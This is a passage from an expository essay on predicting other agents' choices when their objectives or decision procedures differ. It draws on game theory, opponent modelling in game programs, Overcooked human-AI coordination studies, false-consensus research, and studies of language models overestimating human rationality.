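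Yet someone may also cooperate because they have a different objective. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, people dislike unequal outcomes, and each dollar by which you are ahead of others reduces the value of the outcome to you by an amount β. Dhami and al-Nowaihi calculate that a player who expects cooperation will return it only if β is above 0.67. They report estimates of β of 0.6 for 40% of people and 0 for the rest, so they doubt that such preferences explain much cooperation.

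However, their calculation averages the difference in payoffs over both players, which halves its effect. In Fehr and Schmidt's own formula for two players, getting 3 when the other gets nothing is worth 3 − 3β, which is less than 2 if β is above one third. By that formula, 40% of people would rather cooperate than defect if they were sure the other player would cooperate. So if Ann cooperates, she may think that Bob's choice will match hers, or she may just not want to leave him with nothing.

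### When the true type is missing

We can describe a mistake about the other player's objective in terms of types if a type includes an objective as well as beliefs. If a simulator is certain that the target wants dollars for itself, every target type in the simulator's type space has that objective. If the target wants something else, its true type isn't in the space.

Any finite type space leaves out some beliefs or objectives that a player could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem for beliefs and quotes Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg's point that choosing a type space means assuming that the players treat only the beliefs in it as possible. Leaving out an objective similarly means assuming that the players treat it as impossible.

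Some results still hold because they concern only the simulator's own beliefs. Ann can still form a massaged belief hierarchy if the game she imagines has a Nash equilibrium, and the choice she bases on it is still rational given her beliefs. The results that fail concern what the target does or what the players believe in common.

The theorem about dominated options no longer predicts the target's choice. Suppose Bob wants the two players' total in the Prisoner's Dilemma to be as large as possible. If Ann cooperates, the total is 4 when he cooperates and 3 when he defects. If she defects, it is 3 when he cooperates and 2 when he defects. He therefore cooperates whatever he expects her to do, but Ann has deleted cooperation as irrational. When he cooperates, the only explanation available in her type space is that he isn't rational.

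Ann and Bob also lack a shared understanding of the game. Ann believes that Bob wants dollars and, by proposition 1, that this is common belief between them, but Bob knows that he doesn't want dollars. If he also assumes that she wants what he wants, each is certain that they agree about the game, although they have different games in mind. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for a Nash equilibrium require the players to know each other's payoffs, so those conditions can't hold either.

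Propositions 4 and 5 still hold in the game Ann imagines, but she can no longer rely on them in the game she is playing. Suppose Bob values each outcome by his own dollars minus twice Ann's. Mutual defection is worth −1 to him and mutual cooperation −2, so mutual cooperation no longer Pareto-dominates mutual defection. Bob would defect even if he were certain that Ann would match him. Ann cooperates because she is certain that he will match her, and she gets nothing because he defects.

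The same problem arises when players move in turn. In the earlier game with four cells, Player 1 moved from A to B because Player 2 would do best to stop there, with 4 for Player 1 and 3 for Player 2. But if Player 2 wants to finish ahead, stopping at B would leave it one point behind, so it does better to move on to C. Player 1 will then go to D, where each gets 2, and so ends with less than the 3 it had at A.

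Game theorists have long disagreed about what a player should believe after an unexpected move like this. They therefore also disagree about whether common knowledge of rationality is enough for players to follow the solution found by reasoning back from the end of the game. Player 1 might conclude that Player 2 is irrational, or that Player 2 expects Player 1 to make a mistake at C. If Player 1's type space contains only one objective for Player 2, Player 1 can't conclude that Player 2 has a different objective.

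Adding more types is not enough to fix this. Mathematicians have constructed a universal type space for probabilistic beliefs, which in a sense contains all the others, but it covers only beliefs about a given list of unknowns. If the target's objective isn't on that list, it isn't in the space. If the list included every possible objective, common belief in rationality would rule out nothing, because every option is best under some objective. To make a prediction, the simulator would then need to know how likely each objective is, which is Kadane and Larkey's question applied to what the other player wants.

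## What happens when the other agent's objective is different

A simulator that attributes the wrong objective to a target will sometimes still predict the target's choice correctly. The options the two agents face determine whether the prediction is correct and how serious a mistake is.

Suppose two delivery robots meet at a junction. The simulator has to decide whether to go or yield. The target chooses between a fast and a slow route through the junction without considering what the simulator will do. Each route has a score for speed and a score for care, and the target's objective is a weighted average of the two.

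| Target's route | Speed | Care | Value if speed has weight 0.6 | Value if speed has weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Slow | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

If *w* is the weight on speed, the fast route is worth 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*, and the slow route is worth 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*. The target prefers the fast route if *w* is above 7/13 (about 0.54).

Robots with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 have nearly the same objective. They agree on every score in the table and would make the same choice at most junctions. But if a simulator with a weight of 0.5 assumes that a target with a weight of 0.6 shares its weight, it predicts the slow route and the target takes the fast one. A simulator with a weight of 0.1 would make the same wrong prediction about that target, but it would correctly predict a target with a weight of 0.5, even though 0.1 and 0.5 are four times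 as far apart as 0.5 and 0.6. The prediction is correct when both weights fall on the same side of 0.54.

### What a wrong prediction costs

The simulator's own payoffs are as follows.

| | Target takes the slow route | Target takes the fast route |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator goes** | 4 | −10 |
| **Simulator yields** | 1 | 1 |

If the simulator expects the target to take the fast route and the target takes the slow one, the simulator yields unnecessarily and gets 1 instead of 4, a loss of 3. If it expects the slow route and the target takes the fast one, the simulator gets −10 instead of 1, a loss of 11.

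Let *p* be the probability that the target takes the fast route. Going is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*. This is more than 1 only if *p* is below 3/14, or about 0.21. (The threshold is the smaller loss divided by the sum of the two losses.)

The simulator can therefore do badly even when its predictions are usually right. Suppose three quarters of the robots it meets have a weight of 0.5 and the rest have a weight of 0.6. If it assumes they are all like itself, it always predicts the slow route and is right 75% of the time. But if it goes each time because of that prediction, it earns 0.5 on average, half of what it would earn by always yielding.

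A single best guess about the target's objective can mislead the simulator in the same way. If the simulator treats all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 as equally likely, its best guess is 0.5, which points to the slow route. But 31% of that range lies above 0.54, so the simulator should yield. Going would become the better choice only if the simulator narrowed the range to between about 0.43 and 0.57.

### How large an error a prediction can survive

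The simulator may not know the target's exact objective but still know roughly how far off its estimates could be. Let *û*(*a*) be the value that it thinks option *a* has for the target, and *u*(*a*) the true value. Suppose that no estimate is off by more than *e*, and that *a*\* is the option with the highest estimate. Then, for any other option *a*:

*u*(*a*\*) ≥ *û*(*a*\*) − *e*

*u*(*a*) ≤ *û*(*a*) + *e*

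Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

*u*(*a*\*) − *u*(*a*) ≥ *û*(*a*\*) − *û*(*a*) − 2*e*

If *a*\* leads every other option by more than 2*e*, the right-hand side is positive, so *a*\* is the target's best option. The lead must exceed 2*e* because the simulator may have overestimated *a*\* by *e* and underestimated the next-best option by *e*.

With an attributed weight of 0.5, the slow route leads by 0.5, so the prediction is safe if each value is off by less than 0.25. If the true weight is 0.6, the estimate for the fast route is off by 0.8 and the estimate for the slow route by 0.5, both well above that limit. With an attributed weight of 0.2, the slow route leads by 8.0 to 3.6, so the prediction is safe if each value is off by less than 2.2.

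This margin condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the simulator overestimates both routes by 3, the lead and the prediction stay the same, even though *e* is now 3. Errors can affect the prediction only when they change the difference between two options. Knowing how the errors are related therefore allows a less strict test than knowing only how large they might be.

The size of *e* has to allow for anything the simulator has left out. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.6 but also cares about its battery, and the battery drain on the fast route costs it 1 point. The fast route is then worth 5.8 and the slow route 6, so the target takes the slow one. A simulator that knew the exact weight but not about the battery would calculate a lead of 0.8 for the fast route and wrongly predict that the target would take it. This kind of error is hard to limit, because the simulator would have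 to estimate the importance of things it hasn't thought of.

The condition also identifies only the target's best option, which the target may not take. Under the Boltzmann rule from the section on inferring goals, a target with a weight of 0.5 and a β of 1 takes the fast route 38% of the time. The simulator should yield to this target even if it knows the target's objective perfectly. Going would be worthwhile only if the slow route's value to the target exceeded the fast route's by about 1.3.

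### Game programs that model a different opponent

Programs that play chess or checkers have to predict an opponent at every move. They usually can't calculate to the end of the game, so they look a limited number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach with an evaluation function. The standard method, minimax, assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that leads to the lowest score according to the program's own function. In *Nosce Hostem*, a doctoral thesis on alternatives to minimax, Donkers (2003) points out that a real opponent is unlikely to use the same function and the same search.

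Minimax correctly assumes that the opponent is trying to win. But a program chooses its moves by comparing scores, and two programs with that same aim can score a position differently. So for predicting a program's next move, its evaluation function serves as its objective.

In 1993, two groups independently dropped the assumption that both players score positions with the same function. Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues (1993), in *Potential Applications of Opponent-Model Search*, proposed to outwit fallible opponents by anticipating their errors. In opponent-model search, the program still tries to reach positions that it scores highly itself, but it predicts the opponent's replies with the opponent's function. The other group, Carmel and Markovitch (1994), noted in *The M\* Algorithm* that a minimax program plays the same way against a novice as against an expert. Their version also lets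 the program's model of the opponent include the opponent's model of the program, and so on to further levels.

Donkers illustrates the method with a small example. The program can play X, which is worth 7 under either method, or Y, which the opponent can answer in two ways. The opponent wants a low score.

| Reply to Y | Score by the program's function | Score by the opponent's function |
|---|---|---|
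| First reply | 8 | 6 |
| Second reply | 6 | 7 |

A minimax program predicts the second reply, so it values Y at 6 and plays X. With opponent-model search, the program predicts the first reply, values Y at 8 and plays it. If the model is wrong and the opponent scores positions as the program does, the program gets 6. Compared with X, playing Y gains 1 if the model is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, so Y is the better move only if the model is right more than half the time. A follow-up by Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues (1994) covered these risks and strategies for managing them.

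Playing X is like yielding at the junction because, by the program's own scores, no reply can leave it with less than 7, whatever the opponent's objective. A minimax program's model of its opponent can therefore be quite wrong without the result falling below the score it calculated. Opponent-model search gives up this protection for a chance at a better result.

Carmel and Markovitch also designed a version for programs that know their model of the opponent's scores is off by at most ε. In the example, the two replies differ by 1 on the opponent's function, so under the margin condition the program can rely on the first reply only if ε is below 0.5. Otherwise it has to allow for either reply, so it values Y at 6 and plays X. As ε grows, this method turns into minimax.

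Carmel and Markovitch tested opponent-model search in checkers. According to Donkers, a program with a correct model of its opponent did better than minimax, and its advantage grew when the opponent looked less far ahead or had a worse evaluation function. An incorrect model could make the program play worse. Their learning algorithm needed only a few examples to build a model that agreed almost perfectly with the opponent when it was given a list of features that included all those the opponent used.

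Donkers found that minimax got one of the opponent's preferences wrong in some of these checkers games, even though both players used the same function. That function was a player's advantage in material minus 0.004 times the number of pieces on the board, so each player slightly preferred to have fewer pieces in play. Minimax predicts the opponent by reversing the sign of the whole function, so it treated the opponent as preferring more pieces. It would predict that the opponent would avoid an even trade that the opponent in fact wanted. Here the program would have predicted better by computing what it would do in the opponent's place.

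### Knowing the opponent's function exactly

Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2004), in *Opponent-Model Search in Bao*, tested how much a perfect model of the opponent helps. Bao is a board game from Tanzania and Zanzibar in which players move stones around rows of holes. They created five evaluation functions of varying quality and had each play 100 games as the first player against each of the others. The second player always used minimax and searched six moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. When the first player used opponent-model search, it had the second player's exact evaluation function.

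| First player's method | Moves it looked ahead | Games won out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 6 | 986 |
| Minimax | 8 | 1,265 |
| Opponent-model search | 6 | 999 |
| Opponent-model search | 8 | 1,197 |
| Opponent-model search, predicting replies one move deeper | 6 | 1,057 |
| Opponent-model search, predicting replies one move deeper | 8 | 1,367 |
| Opponent-model search, used only to break ties in minimax | 6 | 1,074 |

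At the same search depth, knowing the opponent's evaluation function added only 13 wins, which could easily be due to chance. The player with the best evaluation function won 31 fewer of its 400 games. Looking two moves further ahead with ordinary minimax added far more wins than knowing the opponent's function did.

One reason is that a program can know its opponent's evaluation function and still mispredict its moves. The second player looked six moves ahead on its turn, but the program had already used one move of its own search to reach that turn, so it predicted the reply with a slightly shallower search. The rows with deeper predictions correct for this difference.

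A simulator can also go wrong by assuming that the target is mistaken whenever the two disagree about an outcome. Suppose a game program rates a position as excellent for itself, while its opponent correctly rates it as poor for the program. The program's model predicts that the opponent will go there. The program treats this as a blunder and heads for the position. A minimax program would assume that the opponent avoids the position, so the same misjudgement would often have no effect. Donkers and colleagues therefore recommend that a program using opponent-model search should not overestimate positions unless its opponent overestimates them too.

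The last row of the table shows a cautious way to use a model. The program used it only to choose between moves that minimax rated equally, so a wrong model could not lead it to a move with a lower minimax score. The model changed the program's usual move less than twice a game on average, yet the program won 88 more games than plain minimax at the same depth.

Another approach is to assign probabilities to several types of opponent instead of relying on a single model, as Donkers, Uiterwijk and van den Herik do in *Probabilistic Opponent-Model Search*. The simulator at the junction could do the same with several weights. In the Bao experiments in Donkers's thesis, this usually did better than opponent-model search, and in some cases it beat minimax by a small but significant margin. But the probabilities that best predicted the opponent's moves did not lead to the most wins. Unequal losses,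 like the 3 and 11 at the junction, could produce this result, because a player may do better to assign extra probability to the type of opponent that would hurt it most.

Donkers concluded that opponent-model search was less widely useful than researchers had hoped. It needs much more computation than minimax, and without precautions it is likely to make a program play worse.

### When the objective is shared and the prediction still fails

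An agent can also mispredict a partner who wants exactly what it wants. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, so the rules give them the same objective.

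Much of the training for game-playing agents is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games without training against humans. Carroll and colleagues argue that competition hides a weakness in the method. In one of their examples, an agent expects perfect play from its opponent and chooses a move that should earn it 3, but it gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In a matching example with a shared payoff, the agent relies on its partner to help it reach an outcome worth 8, but the partner makes a mistake and they both get 1.

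The researchers trained two kinds of agent without human data, one by self-play and one with a population of other agents. They then made simple models of human players by training networks to imitate recordings of people playing together. They had 12 to 17 usable recordings for each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to build a model for training a third kind of agent, and the other half to build a separate model for testing all three.

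Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with each other but much worse when paired with the human model. They struggled even to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did considerably better.

The human model played imperfectly, which would lower any partner's score. To see how much of the drop this explained, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the model they used for testing. It scored lower than a pair of self-play agents but much higher than a self-play agent paired with the same human model. The partner's mistakes therefore explain only part of the drop.

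Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all five, its advantage was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01 against the self-play agent and *p* < 0.01 against the agent trained with a population), though smaller than in the tests with the human model. They suspect the advantage was smaller because people adapt. When an agent kept taking one path to the delivery point, for example, people learned to stay out of its way.

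The self-play agents seem to have done badly because they expected people to play as they did. In one kitchen, where players have to move around a ring, the agents usually expected everyone to go clockwise for some parts of the task and anticlockwise for others. People had no such rule, so the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way. In another kitchen with two pots, the agents had learned to use only the top one, and they would wait there for a soup while their human partner was filling the bottom pot.

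These agents had learned to act as if their partner were a copy of themselves, though they didn't explicitly simulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues checked how well each agent's own policy predicted people's moves, and the self-play policies did poorly. In the formula from the first section, *O* and *u* were right and *D* was wrong.

A model of the partner can make things worse even when both agents share an objective. The researchers built a planner that calculated its moves from a model of its partner. It did well when given the exact model it would be tested with, but when given the other human model, it could get stuck in loops and do much worse.

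### Later results in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result, that practice with an erratic human model might have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations, whether or not the model resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but acknowledged that self-play might do better if agents had to learn many different kitchens.

Later work has shown that variety does help. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looks for ways of playing that work badly with one another, such as going clockwise and going anticlockwise, and trains an agent to cope with all of them. In a study in the ring-shaped kitchen, this was the only agent with which people scored higher than 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner (*p* = 0.045). Ordinary self-play produced a convention that worked well in half of the situations where conventions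 mattered, which may explain why self-play agents can seem competent for a while before they block someone's way.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the environment. Its agent did better than earlier methods when paired with imitations of people in the five original kitchens. The researchers also had 73 people play with this agent and five other agents in two of the kitchens, and report that it coordinated best with these new partners. It had trained with self-play agents, so a simulator may not need a close model of people if it has practised with enough kinds of partner.

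### Different procedures and different objectives

Training with varied partners doesn't prepare an agent for people with other objectives if all the partners have the same one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of *Overcooked* with both onions and tomatoes. A method called FCP first trains a pool of partners by self-play, then trains an agent to work with all of them. Tomato soup takes many extra moves in this kitchen, so every partner in the pool learns to make onion soup, though they may make it in many different ways. When the agent then meets a person who dislikes onions and gathers only tomatoes, it ruins their soup. The paper's solution is to add partners with other preferences to the pool, even if those preferences lower the game score.

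The junction example shows why an agent needs to know which kind of failure it faces. Suppose two targets have both taken the fast route every day. One has a weight of 0.6. The other has the simulator's own weight of 0.5, but it learned to drive with partners who always used the fast lane and has never tried anything else. A record of past choices predicts both equally well until roadworks reduce the fast route's speed score from 10 to 8. For the target with a weight of 0.6, the fast route is then worth 5.6 and the slow route 6.0, so it switches. The other target keeps taking the fast route out of habit.

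To predict the habitual target, the simulator has to learn how the target drives. It can do this from recordings, as in *Overcooked*, or by practicing with many kinds of driver. The simulator could also point out that the slow route is better, because the target would agree once it compared the two. None of these methods requires a new estimate of what the target wants.

The target with a weight of 0.6 has already compared the routes, and before the roadworks it was right to take the fast one. Advice about how to reach the simulator's goal wouldn't change its choice. More recordings from the same junction wouldn't reveal its weight, since any weight above 0.54 produces the same choices there. Reasoning more deeply about the target would only repeat the calculation with the wrong weight. The simulator needs to see the target choose between other routes, or get some other kind of evidence.

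Treating one failure as the other causes new errors. In *Overcooked*, an agent that explained every surprise by a difference in objectives might conclude that its partner has a special liking for the bottom pot, and keep filling that pot when the top one was closer. An agent that explained every surprise by a difference in procedure might treat the person with the tomatoes as a clumsy cook of onion soup, and helpfully add an onion. (How an agent can test which input is wrong comes later.)

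## How far people and language models assume that others are like themselves

The robot at the junction erred by assuming that every other robot gave speed the same weight as it did. This is projection, which means attributing one's own beliefs, objective or way of deciding to another agent without evidence that it shares them. People seem to do it too. In 1931, Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport noticed that the more students admitted to cheating in exams, the more cheating they expected from other students.

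### Guessing how many others would do the same

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board and count the people who commented on it. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half the students and "Repent" for the rest. Students could refuse and still get their course credit. After deciding, each student estimated how many others would agree to wear the board.

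| Sign | Students who agreed to wear it | Average estimate by those who agreed | Average estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| "Repent" | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Both | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% |

Students thought that most others would make the same choice they did, whichever choice that was. Ross and colleagues called this a false consensus. They claimed only that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who reject it do, not that people always believe they are in the majority. For example, someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but may still think it less unusual than other people do.

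The effect also appeared in questionnaires. In one, 320 students read about situations such as being asked to let a supermarket use their filmed praise in a television advertisement. Those who would agree thought 76% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse thought 57% would agree. Across four such situations, the average difference between the two groups' estimates was 17 percentage points. In another questionnaire, 80 students described themselves and then estimated how many students were like them. On 32 of the 34 usable questions, including whether they preferred brown bread to white, students thought their own answer was more common than students who answered differently did. The difference was negligible for everyday activities such as playing tennis.

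Students who refused to wear the board also drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who had agreed than about someone who had refused. A simulator that projects may similarly attribute a failed prediction to the target's strange character when the cause was an ordinary difference in preferences.

### When one's own choice is good evidence

The gap between the two groups means that at least one group's estimate was wrong. But Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that it doesn't mean anyone reasoned badly. A student who decides to wear the board has observed one student's decision, their own, which is some evidence about what other students will do.

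Suppose a student initially treats every proportion of others agreeing, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, seeing one randomly chosen student agree should raise the expected proportion from 50% to 67%, and seeing one refuse should lower it to 33%. Students who treat their own decision as that one observation should make the same estimates. Those who agreed actually estimated 62% and those who refused 33%, so the gap was slightly smaller than this argument would justify.

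Most people know something about their peers in advance. We can represent that knowledge as *a* earlier observations of people agreeing and *b* of people refusing, where *a* = *b* = 1 stands for treating every proportion as equally likely. The justified gap is then:

(*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) − *a*/(*a* + *b* + 1) = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1)

The more a person already knows about their peers, the less their own choice should affect their estimate of what others will choose. The average gap of 29 points for the two signs is reasonable if the students' earlier knowledge is worth about 2.4 observations, and the 17-point gap in the questionnaire is reasonable if it is worth about 4.8. The 40-point gap for "Repent" is harder to defend, because it would make sense only for students who expected nearly all their peers to agree or nearly all to refuse, but didn't know which.

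This defence also explains why projection often works. If 70% of people hold some view and you predict a random person's view from your own, you will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). That is better than random guessing, but worse than the 70% you would get by always predicting the majority view, if you knew what it was.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, used people's errors to separate justified projection from excessive projection. In their example, 70% of film-goers like each of actors A and B, and 30% like each of C and D. Someone who likes A, B and C doesn't know which of these tastes is unusual, so it is sensible to guess that all three are more popular than D. If this person guesses 60% for each of the three and 40% for D, the errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10 percentage points. On average, they don't overestimate the popularity of the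 actors they like any more than that of the one they dislike. If the guesses are 80% and 20%, the errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10, so they do overestimate the actors they like more. Krueger and Clement count only this second pattern as bias.

In one study, 122 students agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality test, then estimated how many adults would agree with each. The average correlation between a student's own answers and estimates was 0.35. The average correlation between their answers and the errors in their estimates was 0.16, which was statistically significant. Written warnings about the bias didn't reduce it, and neither did showing students the true percentage after every estimate.

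In another experiment, students saw the answers of 20 randomly chosen people who all agreed with one another, and the students' own answers still biased their estimates. By the formula above, someone who starts with an open mind and sees 20 answers should let their own answer move the estimate by only about 4 points. Dawes seems right that people should use their own choices as evidence, but they keep doing so after seeing better evidence.

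### Projection in games

Projection is harder to detect in a game because players also base their choices on what they expect others to do. In *Isn't everyone like me?*, Rubinstein and Salant (2016) looked for a game in which projection and good strategy would have opposite effects.

| | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 30, 30 | 30, 70 |
| **Player chooses B** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

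Option A pays 30 for certain. Option B pays 70 if the opponent chooses A and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 70*p*, where *p* is the probability that the opponent chooses A. A risk-neutral player who wants money should choose B once *p* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. More cautious players have a higher threshold, but they should also be more inclined to choose B as *p* rises. If players projected their own choices onto others, however, those who chose A would expect A from others more than those who chose B would.

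Rubinstein and Salant analysed 547 people, recruited from a pool in which nearly everyone had studied game theory. Participants first ranked the four outcomes, and these rankings identified the 74% who mainly wanted money for themselves. Among those who chose before stating their beliefs, players who picked A thought on average that 60% of others would pick it too, while players who picked B thought 46% would. Given the A players' average belief, the expected payoff was 42 from B and only 30 from A. When participants stated their beliefs before choosing, the averages were closer, at 59% and 51%, but A players still gave the higher estimate, as projection predicts.

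This is good evidence that people expect others to choose as they do, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to expect it. The test assumes that a player's beliefs are independent of their attitude to risk, and by Dawes's argument they might not be. A cautious player who finds it hard to give up a certain 30 has learnt that at least one person feels this way, and can reasonably expect more people to choose A than a less cautious player would.

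Rubinstein and Salant also had 184 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, to show why that game can't settle whether players project their own choices onto others. About 36% ranked mutual cooperation as the best outcome and cooperating alone as the worst. These players should cooperate only if they expect cooperation, so their choices may match their beliefs simply because they are responding to what they expect. Another 39% mainly wanted money and should defect whatever they expect. So the finding in the section on epistemic game theory, that cooperators expect others to cooperate and defectors expect them to defect, is not enough to show that either group was projecting.

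People may also project because it is an easy place to start. *Modeling inference of mental states* (Meijering, Taatgen and colleagues) describes a computer model of people playing the game with four cells. The model starts by ignoring the other player. When this stops working, it assumes the other player uses the same strategy and works out a better reply. If that fails too, it assumes the other player uses the better strategy. This reproduces a pattern in the experiments, where people who practised on 24 easy games got nearly all of them right by the end, then did much worse when the harder games began. They had learnt a simple strategy and had no reason to revise it until it failed.

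### The argument from error

All these errors make others look more like the predictor than they are. Rebecca Saxe argued in 2005 that people also make errors that simulation can't explain. If people predict others by running their own decision procedure, any peculiarity of that procedure should appear in their predictions. But people often fail to predict mistakes they would make themselves, and sometimes predict mistakes they wouldn't make. Saxe concluded that people must be relying on a partly false theory of how minds work.

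One of her examples was an experiment by Ted Ruffman with children. A child and another character both know that a dish contains red and green beads. Someone takes out a bead, and only the child knows it is green. When asked what colour the character thinks the bead is, children tend to answer red. A child who imagined knowing only what the character knows would have no more reason to answer red than green. The children seem to apply a rule that people who don't know something will get it wrong.

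In an older example, Ellen Langer reported in 1975 that people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted almost $9 to sell it, while people who had been given one wanted about $2. People who only hear about the experiment don't expect such a difference, and Stich and Nichols used this as evidence against simulation theory.

Goldman's reply to arguments of this kind is that the simulation ran on the wrong inputs. Someone who reads about choosing a ticket has not actually chosen one, and may not imagine what makes a chosen ticket feel more valuable. The same procedure could then give different answers for the reader and the person who chose. Goldman also argued that people often fail to keep their own beliefs and wants out of a simulation, which would explain false consensus.

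The reply works well for the lottery tickets, and researchers could test it by letting the predictors pick a ticket themselves. It works less well for the beads. If the children had used their own knowledge in the simulation, they should have answered green. Goldman could say that they used a false belief about the bead's colour as an input, but they would need a reason to choose that input, and the most likely reason is the rule that Saxe says they are using. Without a separate way to check the inputs, any mistake can be explained by saying that the inputs were wrong.

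Games in which people pretend not to know the solution offer such a check. In online versions of Battleship and Hangman, experimenters showed players where the ships were, or what the word was, and asked them to play as if they didn't know. The players were simulating themselves, so the decision procedure couldn't differ between simulator and target. The experimenters compared this pretence with how people play when they really don't know. The pretenders' choices, and even the time they took to make them, resembled genuine play in both broad patterns and small details. But they also overacted, played in a stereotyped way and made poor use of new information.

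These flaws suggest that the pretenders relied partly on a simplified picture of how they play, which is closer to using a theory than to running the real procedure. The result therefore partly supports both sides. People can work out fairly well what they would do with different beliefs, but they may do so by consulting a model of themselves.

People find it particularly hard to ignore something they know. Samuel's *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?* describes a task in which a character called Vicki puts a violin in one of four boxes, and adults then judge the situation from her point of view. What they know and she doesn't tends to affect their answers. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge.

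### Language models as predictors of people

This problem is severe when a language model is asked to predict how a student will do on a test, because the model may be able to answer every question the student finds hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to judge the difficulty of test questions in subjects including medicine and mathematics. Models that were good at answering the questions were often bad at judging how hard students found them, even when told to imagine a student of a particular ability.

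The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports how closely models' rankings of the questions matched the students' rankings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average was below 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.34, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44. Combining the best 14 models raised the score only to about 0.66.

Imagining a weaker student may be harder than ignoring a single fact. To predict someone who doesn't know where a violin is, a simulator has to change one belief and can then reason as usual. To predict someone who can't do algebra, it has to use a different reasoning procedure, one that makes mistakes its own would not. In the formula from the first section, an error in the first case is a wrong *b*, and an error in the second is a wrong *D*.

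Even a difference in beliefs can cause trouble when the model has to act on it over many steps. *Emergence* (2025) uses the same language model to run a leader that can see a whole scene and a follower that sees only its immediate surroundings. A leader in this position tends to give instructions that make sense only to someone with its view. The paper addresses this by having the follower ask questions, so that the leader doesn't have to imagine what the follower can see.

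Models also seem to overestimate how much people reason. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had models play a game in which the winner names the number closest to a fraction of the average guess. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models. The opponents described to them ranged from first-year students to experienced scientists. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart". A player who overestimates how many steps of reasoning the others will take names a number that is too low.

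An earlier study, *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), found the same tendency in choices between gambles. It used human choices on 9,831 problems, such as whether to take $5 for certain or a one-in-two chance of $10. The researchers asked models from 2024 to predict what people had chosen and, in a separate task, to choose for themselves. The table shows how closely each set of answers followed the rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

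| Whose answers | Correlation with choosing the higher expected value |
|---|---|
| People's actual choices | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's predictions of people, after reasoning step by step | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o's own choices, after reasoning step by step | 0.90 |

GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.61 with people's actual choices. When it answered without reasoning first, its predictions followed expected value much less closely, but they also matched people's choices less well.

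Liu and colleagues then gave the models 47 cases in which a person had chosen between sets of objects, and asked what the person preferred. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers. Previous research had found that people interpret one another's choices as if those choices were rational, even though their own often aren't. Saxe's argument relies on this kind of mismatch. A model can therefore seem to understand people very well when it is tested on whether people agree with it, and still predict their behaviour badly.

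These models are now old, but newer ones may choose even less like people do. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble in 99% of trials where the gamble was worth more on average than a sure amount, and in 3% of trials where it was worth less. The figures for the older GPT-4o-mini were 83% and 54%. If GPT-5.2 used its own choices to predict people's, it would predict that people are almost perfectly consistent, but its choices alone don't show whether it makes predictions this way.

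Some of the error may come from the objective that a model attributes to people. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) examines predictions of human choices in a social dilemma where players take turns. In one version, the prompt includes the participant's answers to six questions about dividing points with another person. The options in the first question range from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other person to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other person. Models given these answers behaved more like the people they were meant to predict. We can't infer from this what objective the models assumed without the answers, because more information about a person should improve almost any method of prediction.

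### Does a model use its own choices to predict others?

GPT-4o's predictions about gambles resembled its own choices, as they would if it were simulating people with its own procedure. But the same resemblance could arise if it had learnt from economics textbooks that one should maximise expected value, and applied this both to itself and to people. Liu and colleagues suggest that the resemblance may also come from the training text, because editors remove mistakes from much of it. They also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys. It expected monkeys to be less rational than people, which it wouldn't have done if it simply ran its own procedure for every target. Its predictions for monkeys were closer to what humans had actually chosen.

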